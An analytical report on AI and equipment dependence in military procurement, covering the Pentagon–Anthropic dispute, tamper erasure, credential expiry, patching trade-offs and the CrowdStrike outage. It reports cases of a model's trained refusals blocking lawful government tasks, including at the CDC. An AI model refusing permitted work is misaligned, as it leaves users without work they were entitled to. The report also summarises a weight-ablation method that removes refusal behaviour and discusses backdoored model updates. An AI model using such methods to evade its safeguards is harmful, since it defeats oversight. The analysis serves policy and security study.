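| Pentagon's 2025 AI guide | Guidance | Nobody, though it explains a compulsory process |
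| NSA guidance under section 6601 | Guidance | Nobody |
| JSP 936, part 1 | Binding ministry policy | Ministry of Defence staff; suppliers through contracts |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Member governments |

Some civilian products face firmer rules than military AI. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to withstand data poisoning and adversarial inputs, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts products made exclusively for defence, but from December 2027 it will require makers of most other connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026, those makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. British law has banned the sale of connected consumer goods, such as doorbells, that come with a universal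 default password since April 2024. A few years earlier, American testers had found default passwords on several weapon systems.

These laws would suit a cut-off weapon badly even without the exemptions, because they assume that the maker can learn of a flaw and deliver a fix. The rules for card terminals in shops are a closer civilian model. Thieves can steal a terminal and open it in private, so the payment card companies require terminals to detect being opened and erase their cryptographic keys. This requirement needed no statute, because a manufacturer that does not comply cannot get its terminals approved. A defence ministry could set the same requirement for the drones it buys.

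## Who can change, repair or switch off a deployed system

Besides requiring tamper sensors and signed updates, a buyer has to decide who can change the system after delivery. A developer with access to a deployed model can correct it, but can also disable it or alter its behaviour. If the developer has no access, it cannot interfere, but the armed forces have to put up with the model's mistakes until a replacement arrives.

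No technical measure fully separates the power to repair a system from the power to sabotage it, because an engineer who can install good weights can also install bad ones. Requiring a second signature from the army makes abuse harder but also delays urgent fixes. The Starshield failures of October 2026 show the risk of depending on a supplier, because the crews who lost drones in flight had no way to lift the speed limit.

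### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

The best-documented dispute over this kind of control is between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute arose.

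Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all such limits and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, in the same strategy that asks for new models within 30 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

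On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days. He also threatened to declare it essential to national security instead, and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and allowed six months for the transition.

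The Pentagon's concern is reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) points to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception. No commander could plan around such a call. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

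The Pentagon's clause does not address Amodei's objection about reliability. A use can be lawful even if the model has never passed a test for it, and the developer often knows better than the customer where a model fails. An army that insists on "any lawful use" therefore has to find out where the model fails through its own testing.

### What the Pentagon feared and what the record showed

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Lin compared his fears with the evidence on how Claude runs in classified systems.

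| Fear in the memo | Evidence before the court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Once Claude is deployed, Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down |
| Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during an operation | The weights are static; a change requires a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon decides when to install it |
| Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model cannot change by itself |
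| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests |

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene.

Much of this evidence comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business. It is probably accurate, because the government did not rebut it and relied on his description of the testing in its argument. The memo was wrong about how drift happens. A frozen model does not absorb new data, though it can still become less accurate as conditions change.

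The government's case then changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". The government now feared that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned replacement.

This fear has a better technical basis, because a backdoor with an unknown trigger can go undetected in almost any test. But it applies to every vendor of a large model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". That left only its distrust of Anthropic. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the company would sabotage its own product.

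Keeping a vendor out can also make faults harder to find and fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. On a classified network, the company would not have seen the refusals. Someone would have had to notice the pattern, get permission to describe it outside the network, and perhaps wait for a new model.

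### Two statutes, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and the challenges went to different courts. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, issued the second ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on 25 September 2026.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
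| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

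In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on restrictions built into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic had added to the Pentagon's doubts by asking about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, based on media reports that Anthropic put in the record, as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

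In the majority's view, training a model to refuse is a way to "manipulate" its function, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. On this reading, it does not matter that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, because the company shaped the model's behaviour before delivery.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She warned that under a broader reading, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular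 overreach'* that Henderson had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The majority is right, as a matter of engineering, that training determines what a model will do. But that is true of all training, including training a model to follow orders, so "manipulate" sets hardly any limit. The National Law Review analysis adds that a vendor who can cut off access for non-payment or send updates might now qualify as a risk. The court did not decide such a case, and the statute still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

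The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Hegseth's broader order, which barred contractors from any business with Anthropic, remains unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute supported it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He bases this on three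 major cases since 2018, a small sample for a forecast.

### Why a refusal survives a cut link

Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways, and losing the connection to the company affects each differently. The commercial version has live safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but a vendor cannot operate them on a network it cannot reach. Customers promise to follow the usage policy, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on Claude Gov. Restrictions that Anthropic trained into the model are stored in its weights, so they remain in the model when it is disconnected.

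During training, engineers reward the model for refusing some requests and answering others helpfully, and adjust its weights accordingly. The trained model produces a refusal by the same arithmetic as any other reply, one word at a time, without contacting its maker. Because refusals come from the weights, an administrator has no list of forbidden subjects to delete.

Suppose a model can begin its reply with either a refusal, which it scores 5, or an answer, which it scores 1. Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the refusal e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹) = 148.4 ÷ 151.1, or 98 per cent. The same weights produce the same scores for the same request without a network connection. If an officer rewords the request and the scores become 2 and 3, the chance of a refusal falls to 27 per cent. A trained refusal is therefore lasting but not entirely predictable, which makes it awkward to plan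 for.

Someone who holds the weights can sometimes remove it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal numbers while it processed harmful and harmless requests, and found that the difference between the two averages pointed in one direction, r, that largely controlled refusal. With r scaled to length one, they removed that direction from every internal state x:

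x′ = x − (r · x) r

If x is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), x′ is (3, 0), which no longer contains the part of the signal that triggered the refusal. The altered models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their general ability. The method requires access to the weights, and a closed vendor's licence is unlikely to let a customer modify them. Newer models may also resist the method better. An army that used the method would have a model that its maker had never tested.

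It is unclear how far any of this applied to the two disputed uses. Lin's order describes the limits in the Pentagon's policy as purely contractual. The best-documented refusals, at the CDC, involved the commercial model, and no public evidence shows Claude Gov refusing a lawful military task during an operation.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The company says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, and it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later after public criticism.

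OpenAI relies heavily on where its models run. It says the Pentagon gets them only through the cloud and not on edge devices, that the company controls its own safety software, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though his company had just lost the customer to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees they do not get to weigh in on particular military operations, according to a CNBC transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

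On these reported terms, OpenAI has more continuing influence over its deployed models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon would probably not have signed this contract if its main worry had been a vendor's control over deployed models. The contract fits better with the D.C. Circuit's view that the dispute was about a contract term, since OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. The public excerpts do not show whether OpenAI's staff could stop the model during an operation.

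The cloud-only rule matters more to a cut-off unit than the rest of the agreement. Because the model never leaves a data centre, the vendor can repair it quickly, but a forward server cannot keep a copy to use when the link fails.

### Models the armed forces hold themselves

No vendor can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that an army already has. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and its licence lets users modify it. An army can install such a model on a forward server, retrain it on its own reports and keep it for as long as the hardware lasts.

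This independence has drawbacks. No one is obliged to supply the army with patches, so it needs its own engineers to find and fix faults. The enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them, and those that succeed may also work on the army's retrained copy. Open models have also been some months behind the best closed ones, and several of the strongest open models since 2025 come from Chinese companies, which few Western armies would trust.

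An open model is therefore more useful as a backup than as a full replacement. After the ban, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a sign of how deeply a model can become embedded in other software. A unit that already has a tested open model on the same server can keep drafting and summarising, though perhaps less well, when a vendor leaves or the government excludes one. Staff should practise switching beforehand, because prompts written for one model may work badly on another.

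### Buying the data, code and tools

A defence ministry that commissions a custom model can write independence from the vendor into the contract. How much independence it gets depends on which parts of the system the vendor hands over.

| What the armed forces hold | What they can do without the vendor |
|---|---|
| An account on the vendor's cloud | Nothing, if the vendor closes it |
| The weights and the software that runs them | Keep the model working unchanged |
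| Also the training code, and the right to modify the model | Add an adapter or retrain on new examples |
| Also the labelled training data and test collections | Retrain the model fully and check that it kept its old skills |

Under long-standing American procurement rules, the government's rights to technical data and software depend largely on who paid to develop them. If the government paid the full cost, it may normally use them as it likes. If funding was mixed, it can use them for government purposes, including contracts with a competitor, and usually gets unlimited rights after five years. If funding was private, its rights are much narrower, and commercial software generally comes under the vendor's standard licence. The government is entitled to the data it needs to operate and maintain equipment, but not to details of how the manufacturer makes it.

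These rules were written with drawings and source code in mind. A contract for AI should therefore name the weights, labels and test images, or the two sides may later argue over which category they belong to. The ministry also needs to check the delivery. The simplest test is to have its own engineers retrain the model from the delivered files, on a computer the vendor has never touched, and compare the result with the original.

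An army could realistically buy the training data and methods for a drone's detector and retrain it, because the model is small and the army often supplied the pictures. The developer of a large language model is very unlikely to sell its training data and methods, because its business largely depends on them, and few ministries could afford to repeat the training. Escrow is a partial remedy. The vendor deposits its files with a third party, which releases them if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product, but the files are of little use to an army without engineers who can work with them.

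### The F-35's dependence on its makers

The F-35 fighter shows what decades of dependence on a supplier can lead to. The Pentagon planned early on for contractors, chiefly Lockheed Martin, to manage much of the aircraft's upkeep, and did not buy all the technical data it would need to do the work itself. In *F-35 Aircraft* (2023), GAO reported that only about 55 per cent of the American fleet could fly its missions in March 2023, far below the programme's goals, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. Missing data was one cause, along with delays in setting up repair depots, too few spares and too little training, and GAO's figures do not separate their effects. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called the failure to secure the data a serious mistake that had given the contractor a lasting monopoly.

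The aircraft's original logistics software, ALIS, created a second dependence. GAO warned in 2016 that data from the whole American fleet passed through one central entry point and one main computer, neither with a backup, and that a failure could take the fleet offline. In 2020 it reported that one Air Force unit spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds because ALIS did not work properly, equivalent to the work of 25 people at 1,800 hours each. The Pentagon has since been replacing the software.

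In 2025 politicians in several countries that had bought the F-35 asked whether the United States could switch their aircraft off. The Pentagon's programme office denied that there is a "kill switch", and no public evidence contradicts it. But a supplier can make an aircraft less useful without one. The F-35 uses mission data files to recognise enemy radars, and foreign operators rely largely on laboratories in the United States to prepare these files. An aircraft that stops receiving new files can still fly, but over time it will meet more radars that it can't identify, just as an AI model that is no longer updated fails to recognise new vehicles.

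A buyer with enough influence can negotiate better terms. Israel obtained permission to add its own software and electronic-warfare equipment to its F-35s. Such rights are easiest to get before the first order, while the manufacturer still has competitors.

### The right-to-repair dispute

American forces have a similar argument with manufacturers over ordinary equipment. In June 2025 John Phelan, then secretary of the Navy, told Congress that six of the eight ovens on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had been out of order, and that sailors who could have fixed them had to call the contractor. Captain Elle Ekman, a Marine logistics officer, wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that marines in Japan had to send engines back to the United States for repair. In a war, the contractor may be unable to reach the ship, and there may be no safe way to send engines back.

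The military argues that troops need manuals, diagnostic software and permission to make parts, and that contractors charge too much when nobody else may do the work. Supporters add that soldiers who never repair their equipment in peacetime will not know how to do it under fire. Hegseth objects to a vendor's control over an engine for much the same reason that he objects to a vendor's veto over Claude. In April 2025 he ordered the Army to seek repair rights in new contracts and, where possible, in existing ones.

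Manufacturers reply that they paid for many of these designs themselves, and that a competitor with the drawings could profit from their work. They argue that if the Pentagon demands such data as a condition of sale, commercial companies with better customers elsewhere will stop bidding. They also warn that a bad repair can kill the crew and that the maker may be blamed for it. Finally, they point out that the Pentagon can already buy the data. That is true at the start of a programme, but by the time a part breaks there is often only one possible seller, which can set whatever price it likes.

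Both chambers of Congress put repair provisions in their drafts of the fiscal 2026 defence act, but Congress dropped them from the final text. The issue came up again with the fiscal 2027 bill, and Defense Daily reported that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, cast doubt on the reform.

Even a generous repair law would help less with a faulty model than with a broken oven. A sailor with the manual and a spare heating element can restore an oven to its original condition. If a model fails on a new vehicle, restoring it to its original condition won't help, because the fault was there from the start. Diagnostic software and permission to change settings would still help with faults outside the model.

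## Where security and reliability conflict

The security measures that keep an enemy out of a system may also lock out soldiers who have the right to repair it. A hard landing can set off a tamper sensor, and a credential can expire while jamming blocks its renewal. Each protection adds a way for the system to stop working, and the system then stays down until someone arrives who can restore it.

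If a server locks out its rightful users by mistake, an administrator at headquarters can reset it within an hour, but a forward post may have to wait two weeks for someone with the right keys.

### Erasing the wrong devices

A tamper sensor cannot distinguish a crash from an enemy drilling into the device. In an illustrative case, an army sends out 1,000 devices and the enemy captures 1 per cent of them during the mission. The sensors detect 95 per cent of captures but also wrongly trigger erasure on 0.5 per cent of the devices the army still holds.

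1. The enemy captures 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 devices, of which 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 erase themselves.
2. Among the other 990 devices there are 990 × 0.005 = 4.95 false erasures.
3. The total is 14.45 erasures, and 4.95 of them, or 34 per cent, hit the army's own devices.

A false-trigger rate of 0.5 per cent sounds low, but friendly devices outnumber captured ones by 99 to 1.

The benefit of erasure depends on the secret being protected. If every device has its own key, each successful erasure protects that key. But all the devices carry the same model, and the enemy may need only one intact copy. The chance that all ten captured devices erase themselves is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. Over five such missions it falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 per cent, and by then the army has wiped about 25 of its own devices. Erasure can delay the theft of a widely used model but is unlikely to prevent it.

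Designers can reduce false erasures by requiring two sensors to agree. If the sensors' errors are independent, the false-trigger rate falls to 0.005², or 0.0025 per cent, and about one friendly device would be wiped every 40 missions. But both sensors then have to detect a capture, so the chance that all ten captured devices erase themselves drops to 36 per cent. The reduction in false erasures would also be smaller in practice, because a crash would tend to set off both sensors at once.

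The concept paper *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* sets a target of over 99 per cent for detecting tampering with ground sensors and 100 per cent for erasure, but its list of targets has no limit on false alarms. If a false alarm erases a sensor's keys, a technician at a base can reload them in minutes, but in a distant field the device is effectively lost.

At a first alarm, the device can lock instead of destroying its key. It erases the key from working memory but keeps an encrypted copy that the crew can open with a card. It destroys that copy only on stronger evidence of tampering, such as a hole drilled in its case.

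### Credentials that expire before the link returns

How long a credential should last depends on how long the link stays down. Suppose, again for illustration, that a post's outages last three days on average and that the link is as likely to return in one hour as in the next. The server renewed everyone's credentials just before the link failed. The enemy steals a card the same day, and headquarters cancels it as soon as the link is back. If credentials last L days:

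chance that the crew loses access = exp(−L ÷ 3)

thief's average use of the card, in days = 3 × (1 − exp(−L ÷ 3))

| Life of credential | Chance that the crew loses access | Thief's average use | Thief's use if the enemy keeps the link down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 72% | 0.9 days | 1 day |
| 3 days | 37% | 1.9 days | 3 days |
| 7 days | 10% | 2.7 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Under 0.01% | 3.0 days | 30 days |

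If outages end by chance, a 30-day credential looks far better than a 7-day one, because it almost removes the risk to the crew and gives a thief only a few more hours of use. But an enemy who has stolen a credential has a good reason to keep jamming, which lets him use it for the full 30 days. A sensible compromise is a credential that lasts a little longer than the longest outage the unit expects, with permissions that shrink over time.

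*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* sets a much stricter default schedule for sensors and drones than a staffed server would need. After 24 hours without a successful check, a device may no longer recommend attacks. After 72 hours, it may only preserve itself and send a beacon. But the paper also describes ground sensors that stay out for 30 days with only an occasional link of a few bits per second. A sensor that made no contact would do nothing useful for 27 of those days. Longer thresholds would keep it working, but would also give a captor more time with a working device. In the paper's scheme, neighbouring devices can also vouch for each other, which keeps confidence in a device's identity high for 48 hours instead of 24. Several have to agree, because captured devices could vouch for each other too.

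Limits on behaviour can cause the same trouble. One example in the paper allows at most three targeting recommendations an hour, to contain a hijacked model. If ten enemy vehicles appear at once, a working model is also limited to three, and the crew has to find the other seven. The paper does not allow the rules to be changed while the device is disconnected, so nobody at the post could raise the limit. A shutdown caused by a flat clock battery is worse, because it lasts until someone recovers the device or resets it by hand.

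### Installing an update or waiting

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, express the choice between a known flaw and a possibly faulty fix as an inequality. An administrator should install a patch once:

p(fail) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p(breach) × cost of a break-in

p(fail) is the chance that the patch breaks something, and p(breach) is the chance of a break-in if the patch isn't applied. p(fail) falls over time as other users discover whether the patch is bad, while p(breach) rises as attackers learn about the flaw and write tools for it. The best time to patch is as soon as the inequality holds.

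If installation costs next to nothing, only the ratio of the other two costs matters. Call it C, the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of a bad patch. The rule then becomes p(fail) ≤ C × p(breach). The distance to the nearest technician changes C a great deal, as an example with costs in hours of lost service shows:

| | Server with a technician on site | Server with a technician two weeks away |
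|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a bad patch | 4 hours | 336 + 4 = 340 hours |
| Recovery from a break-in | 200 hours | 336 + 200 = 536 hours |
| C | 50 | 1.6 |
| Highest acceptable p(fail) if p(breach) is 1% | 50% | 1.6% |

The staffed server should take almost any patch at once, but the remote one should do so only if the patch is very likely to be sound. If an automatic rollback undoes nine out of ten bad patches within six minutes, the average recovery takes about 34 hours, C rises to about 16, and the remote server can accept a p(fail) of up to 16 per cent. The example leaves out stolen secrets, which would make a break-in more harmful and favour earlier patching.

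Real values for p(fail) are scarce. Adam Shostack, who worked on the 2002 study, wrote in 2004 that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within 30 days. Some of the replaced patches may not have crashed anything, and the figure is more than twenty years old. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams summarise the study's advice in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* as waiting 10 to 30 days after a patch is released. That is probably too long to leave a flaw in a connected system today, because AI models can now carry out much of an intrusion by themselves.

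Ioannidis and colleagues also modelled two kinds of organisation, one military and one financial. The military one, which gave less weight to cost, tended to patch its networks as soon as patches arrived. Both delayed unscheduled patches to users' machines because these were expensive to install. These results follow from assumed preferences rather than a survey of what armies do. Vendors face a similar choice about when to release a patch. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a model that adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch, and finds that the earliest release is not always the cheapest.

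### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world with an update meant to protect them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. At a U.S. House hearing that September, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

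CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a computer for signs of intrusion, and the company frequently sends it files of patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one type of pattern that had 21 fields, although Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months, because every earlier pattern accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the two patterns sent out on 19 July required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of its list in memory and crashed. Because this part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike had checked the file with a validation program, but that program assumed Falcon would supply 21 values. The file contained no program code, and Falcon's AI models were not involved.

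CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then the affected machines could no longer start normally. The usual repair was to restart each one in safe mode and delete the file by hand. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) noted that some machines recovered after repeated restarts, and TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike* reported up to 15 restarts for some machines in Microsoft's cloud. Repeated restarts worked only if the computer fetched the corrected file before it crashed again, so it needed a working connection.

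Disk encryption also hindered repairs. Many companies encrypt their disks with Microsoft's BitLocker, and an administrator normally needs a recovery key to get at the files from outside Windows. Some companies could not reach their keys because of the same outage, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Within a day CrowdStrike published a way to reach safe mode without the key. The method left the encryption intact but took several extra steps. A forward post could keep its recovery keys on paper in a safe, though anyone who captured the safe would have them.

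CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they make the repair look faster than it was. Customers also had help that a cut-off unit would lack. CrowdStrike sent them staff and later introduced automated repairs, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers.

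A computer that was offline during those 78 minutes was unaffected, so isolation can protect a unit from a faulty update as well as a malicious one. But if a courier had brought the same file to a forward post, the server there might have stayed down until a technician came. Many drones have no keyboard or screen for starting safe mode.

CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide where and when to install them. Each stage depends on reports from the machines that went first, and a post that is cut off can't send any. An army should therefore first update connected bases that use the same hardware as the front, even though the front then keeps the old flaw for some days longer. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) calls testing before installation essential, even for critical security patches, but many organisations cannot test everything. The security chief of a New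 York law firm with more than 30 security tools told Fortune (2024) that relying on automatic updates was "almost like a calculated risk".

### Spare units, service ports and logs

A spare server guards against breakdowns but gives the enemy another copy of the model to capture. Suppose each post has an independent 1 per cent chance of capture during a mission. If an army moves three servers from one post to three separate posts, a single shell can no longer destroy them all, but the chance of losing at least one to the enemy rises from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Losing a spare is much less dangerous if its weights are encrypted and the key is kept elsewhere, but the spare is then useless until somebody delivers the key, which may be impossible when the main server fails.

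When a device won't start, a technician can often connect a laptop to a service port, read the memory and reload the software, but someone who captures the device can try the same. Some chips let the maker permanently disable the port by burning a fuse, but a device that later fails to start may then have to be scrapped. The maker can instead lock the port and give technicians a token that opens it. Repairs then require a token nearby, and an enemy who steals one could use it to open the port.

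Network monitoring software gives wide access to an intruder who breaks into it. GAO compares the CrowdStrike failure with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders entered several US federal networks by compromising a program that agencies used to monitor their networks and manage devices. Without such a program, administrators would have had to find faults machine by machine.

Logs present a similar choice, since a crew can't use a log that only headquarters can decrypt. The server could keep an unencrypted log for temperatures, restarts and error codes, and an encrypted one for detections. A technician needs the information in the first log, and it would reveal little to the enemy. Some faults show up only in the detections, however, so the crew would have to send those entries away for analysis.

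A similar conflict arises in federated learning. Sen and Dasgupta describe secure aggregation, in which each unit masks its changes to the model so that the central server can read only the total. This hides what each unit has seen, but it also prevents the server from checking each unit's changes for signs of poisoning.

### Measured costs in time, power and accuracy

Some protections slow a system too little to matter. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured how much a trusted execution environment on a data-centre processor slows down language models. For most typical requests the slowdown was below 7 per cent, and it came mainly from encrypting data on its way to the processor. A forward server with such a processor could tolerate that slowdown.

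Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout takes far longer. In *CryptoNets* (2016), a small neural network built by Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues took 250 seconds to classify encrypted handwritten digits. The system could process about 4,000 images in one batch in that time, and later systems are faster, but a drone with only seconds to act cannot wait for a batch.

The radio time that security requires can be a bigger problem than the computing time. Each quantum-resistant signature in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* takes almost three seconds to send at 9.6 kilobits per second, which gives the enemy more time to locate the transmitter. Creating one takes an estimated 40 to 70 milliseconds on a small microcontroller, based on measured processor cycles. The paper estimates that a sensor's security functions use only about 3 joules a day.

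A smaller signature can make a sensor less reliable. For software on classified systems, the National Security Agency prescribes a type of signature in which the signer uses each part of the key only once and must keep count of the parts used. This works well in an office, but a field sensor that loses its count in a power failure cannot safely sign again, because reusing a part would let an enemy forge signatures. For devices in the field, the paper therefore favors types that need no count. One of these produces a 7,856-byte signature, which takes 6.5 seconds to send at the same speed.

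Training against adversarial inputs costs accuracy. Madry and colleagues did this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by altering each training image in the way that most confused the network, then teaching it the right label. They used small colour photographs of ten kinds of object:

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
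| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Against attacks | 87.3% | 50.0% |

On normal images the hardened network made more than two and a half times as many errors as the unhardened one. Its accuracy was 7.9 points lower on normal images and 46.5 points higher on attacked ones, so if all errors matter equally, it does better overall only when the enemy attacks more than about one image in seven. The attacks tested changed every pixel slightly, whereas a pattern painted on a vehicle changes a few parts of the image a lot. Anyone deciding whether to harden a drone's detector would need the same measurements on military images, under the attacks the enemy is likely to use.

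### Security first or availability first

Nevo and colleagues (2024) make a strong case for strict security in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They advise companies with the most capable models to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. A thief can copy stolen weights endlessly, and no one can recall them, whereas an outage normally ends. By that standard, putting a model on every forward server is already a mistake. CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, was similarly strict about updates in 2021, when it gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

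*How Do You Fix a Flying Computer?* (2020), by Herr, Porada and colleagues from the Atlantic Council, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a private company, argues instead that defence organisations should judge a system by whether it can continue its essential work under attack. It says that the system should lose functions gradually rather than all at once, and that its owners should plan for losses and deliberately practise failure. Swalwell applied the same reasoning to CrowdStrike when he said that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability". He pointed to the security firm Symantec, which crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then added an automatic rollback, released updates gradually and moved code out of the kernel.

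Putting availability first can also go wrong. Herr and colleagues report that officials avoided realistic security tests of the F-35's logistics software because they feared disrupting operations. Avoiding the tests prevented that disruption, but nobody learned how the system would cope with an intruder. Security failures can also cause outages, as the attack on KA-SAT modems did.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest for secrets that stay valuable. The weights of a large language model may be worth stealing for years. A drone detector that its makers replace every month loses value much sooner, although an enemy can still use it to find weaknesses that its successor inherits. An outage can be reversed for equipment, but a crew that loses its defences during an attack may not survive until they come back.

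### A drone, a crewed vehicle and a command server

The same tamper sensor suits some systems much better than others. With the same detection rate (95 per cent) and false-trigger rate (0.5 per cent) as before, the share of erasures that are mistaken depends only on how often the enemy captures the system. The capture rates below are again examples.

| | Expendable drone | Crewed vehicle | Command server |
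|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture per mission | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of erasures that hit one's own side | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| Erasure | Automatic | Automatic for stored secrets, never for driving or self-defence | On a person's order |
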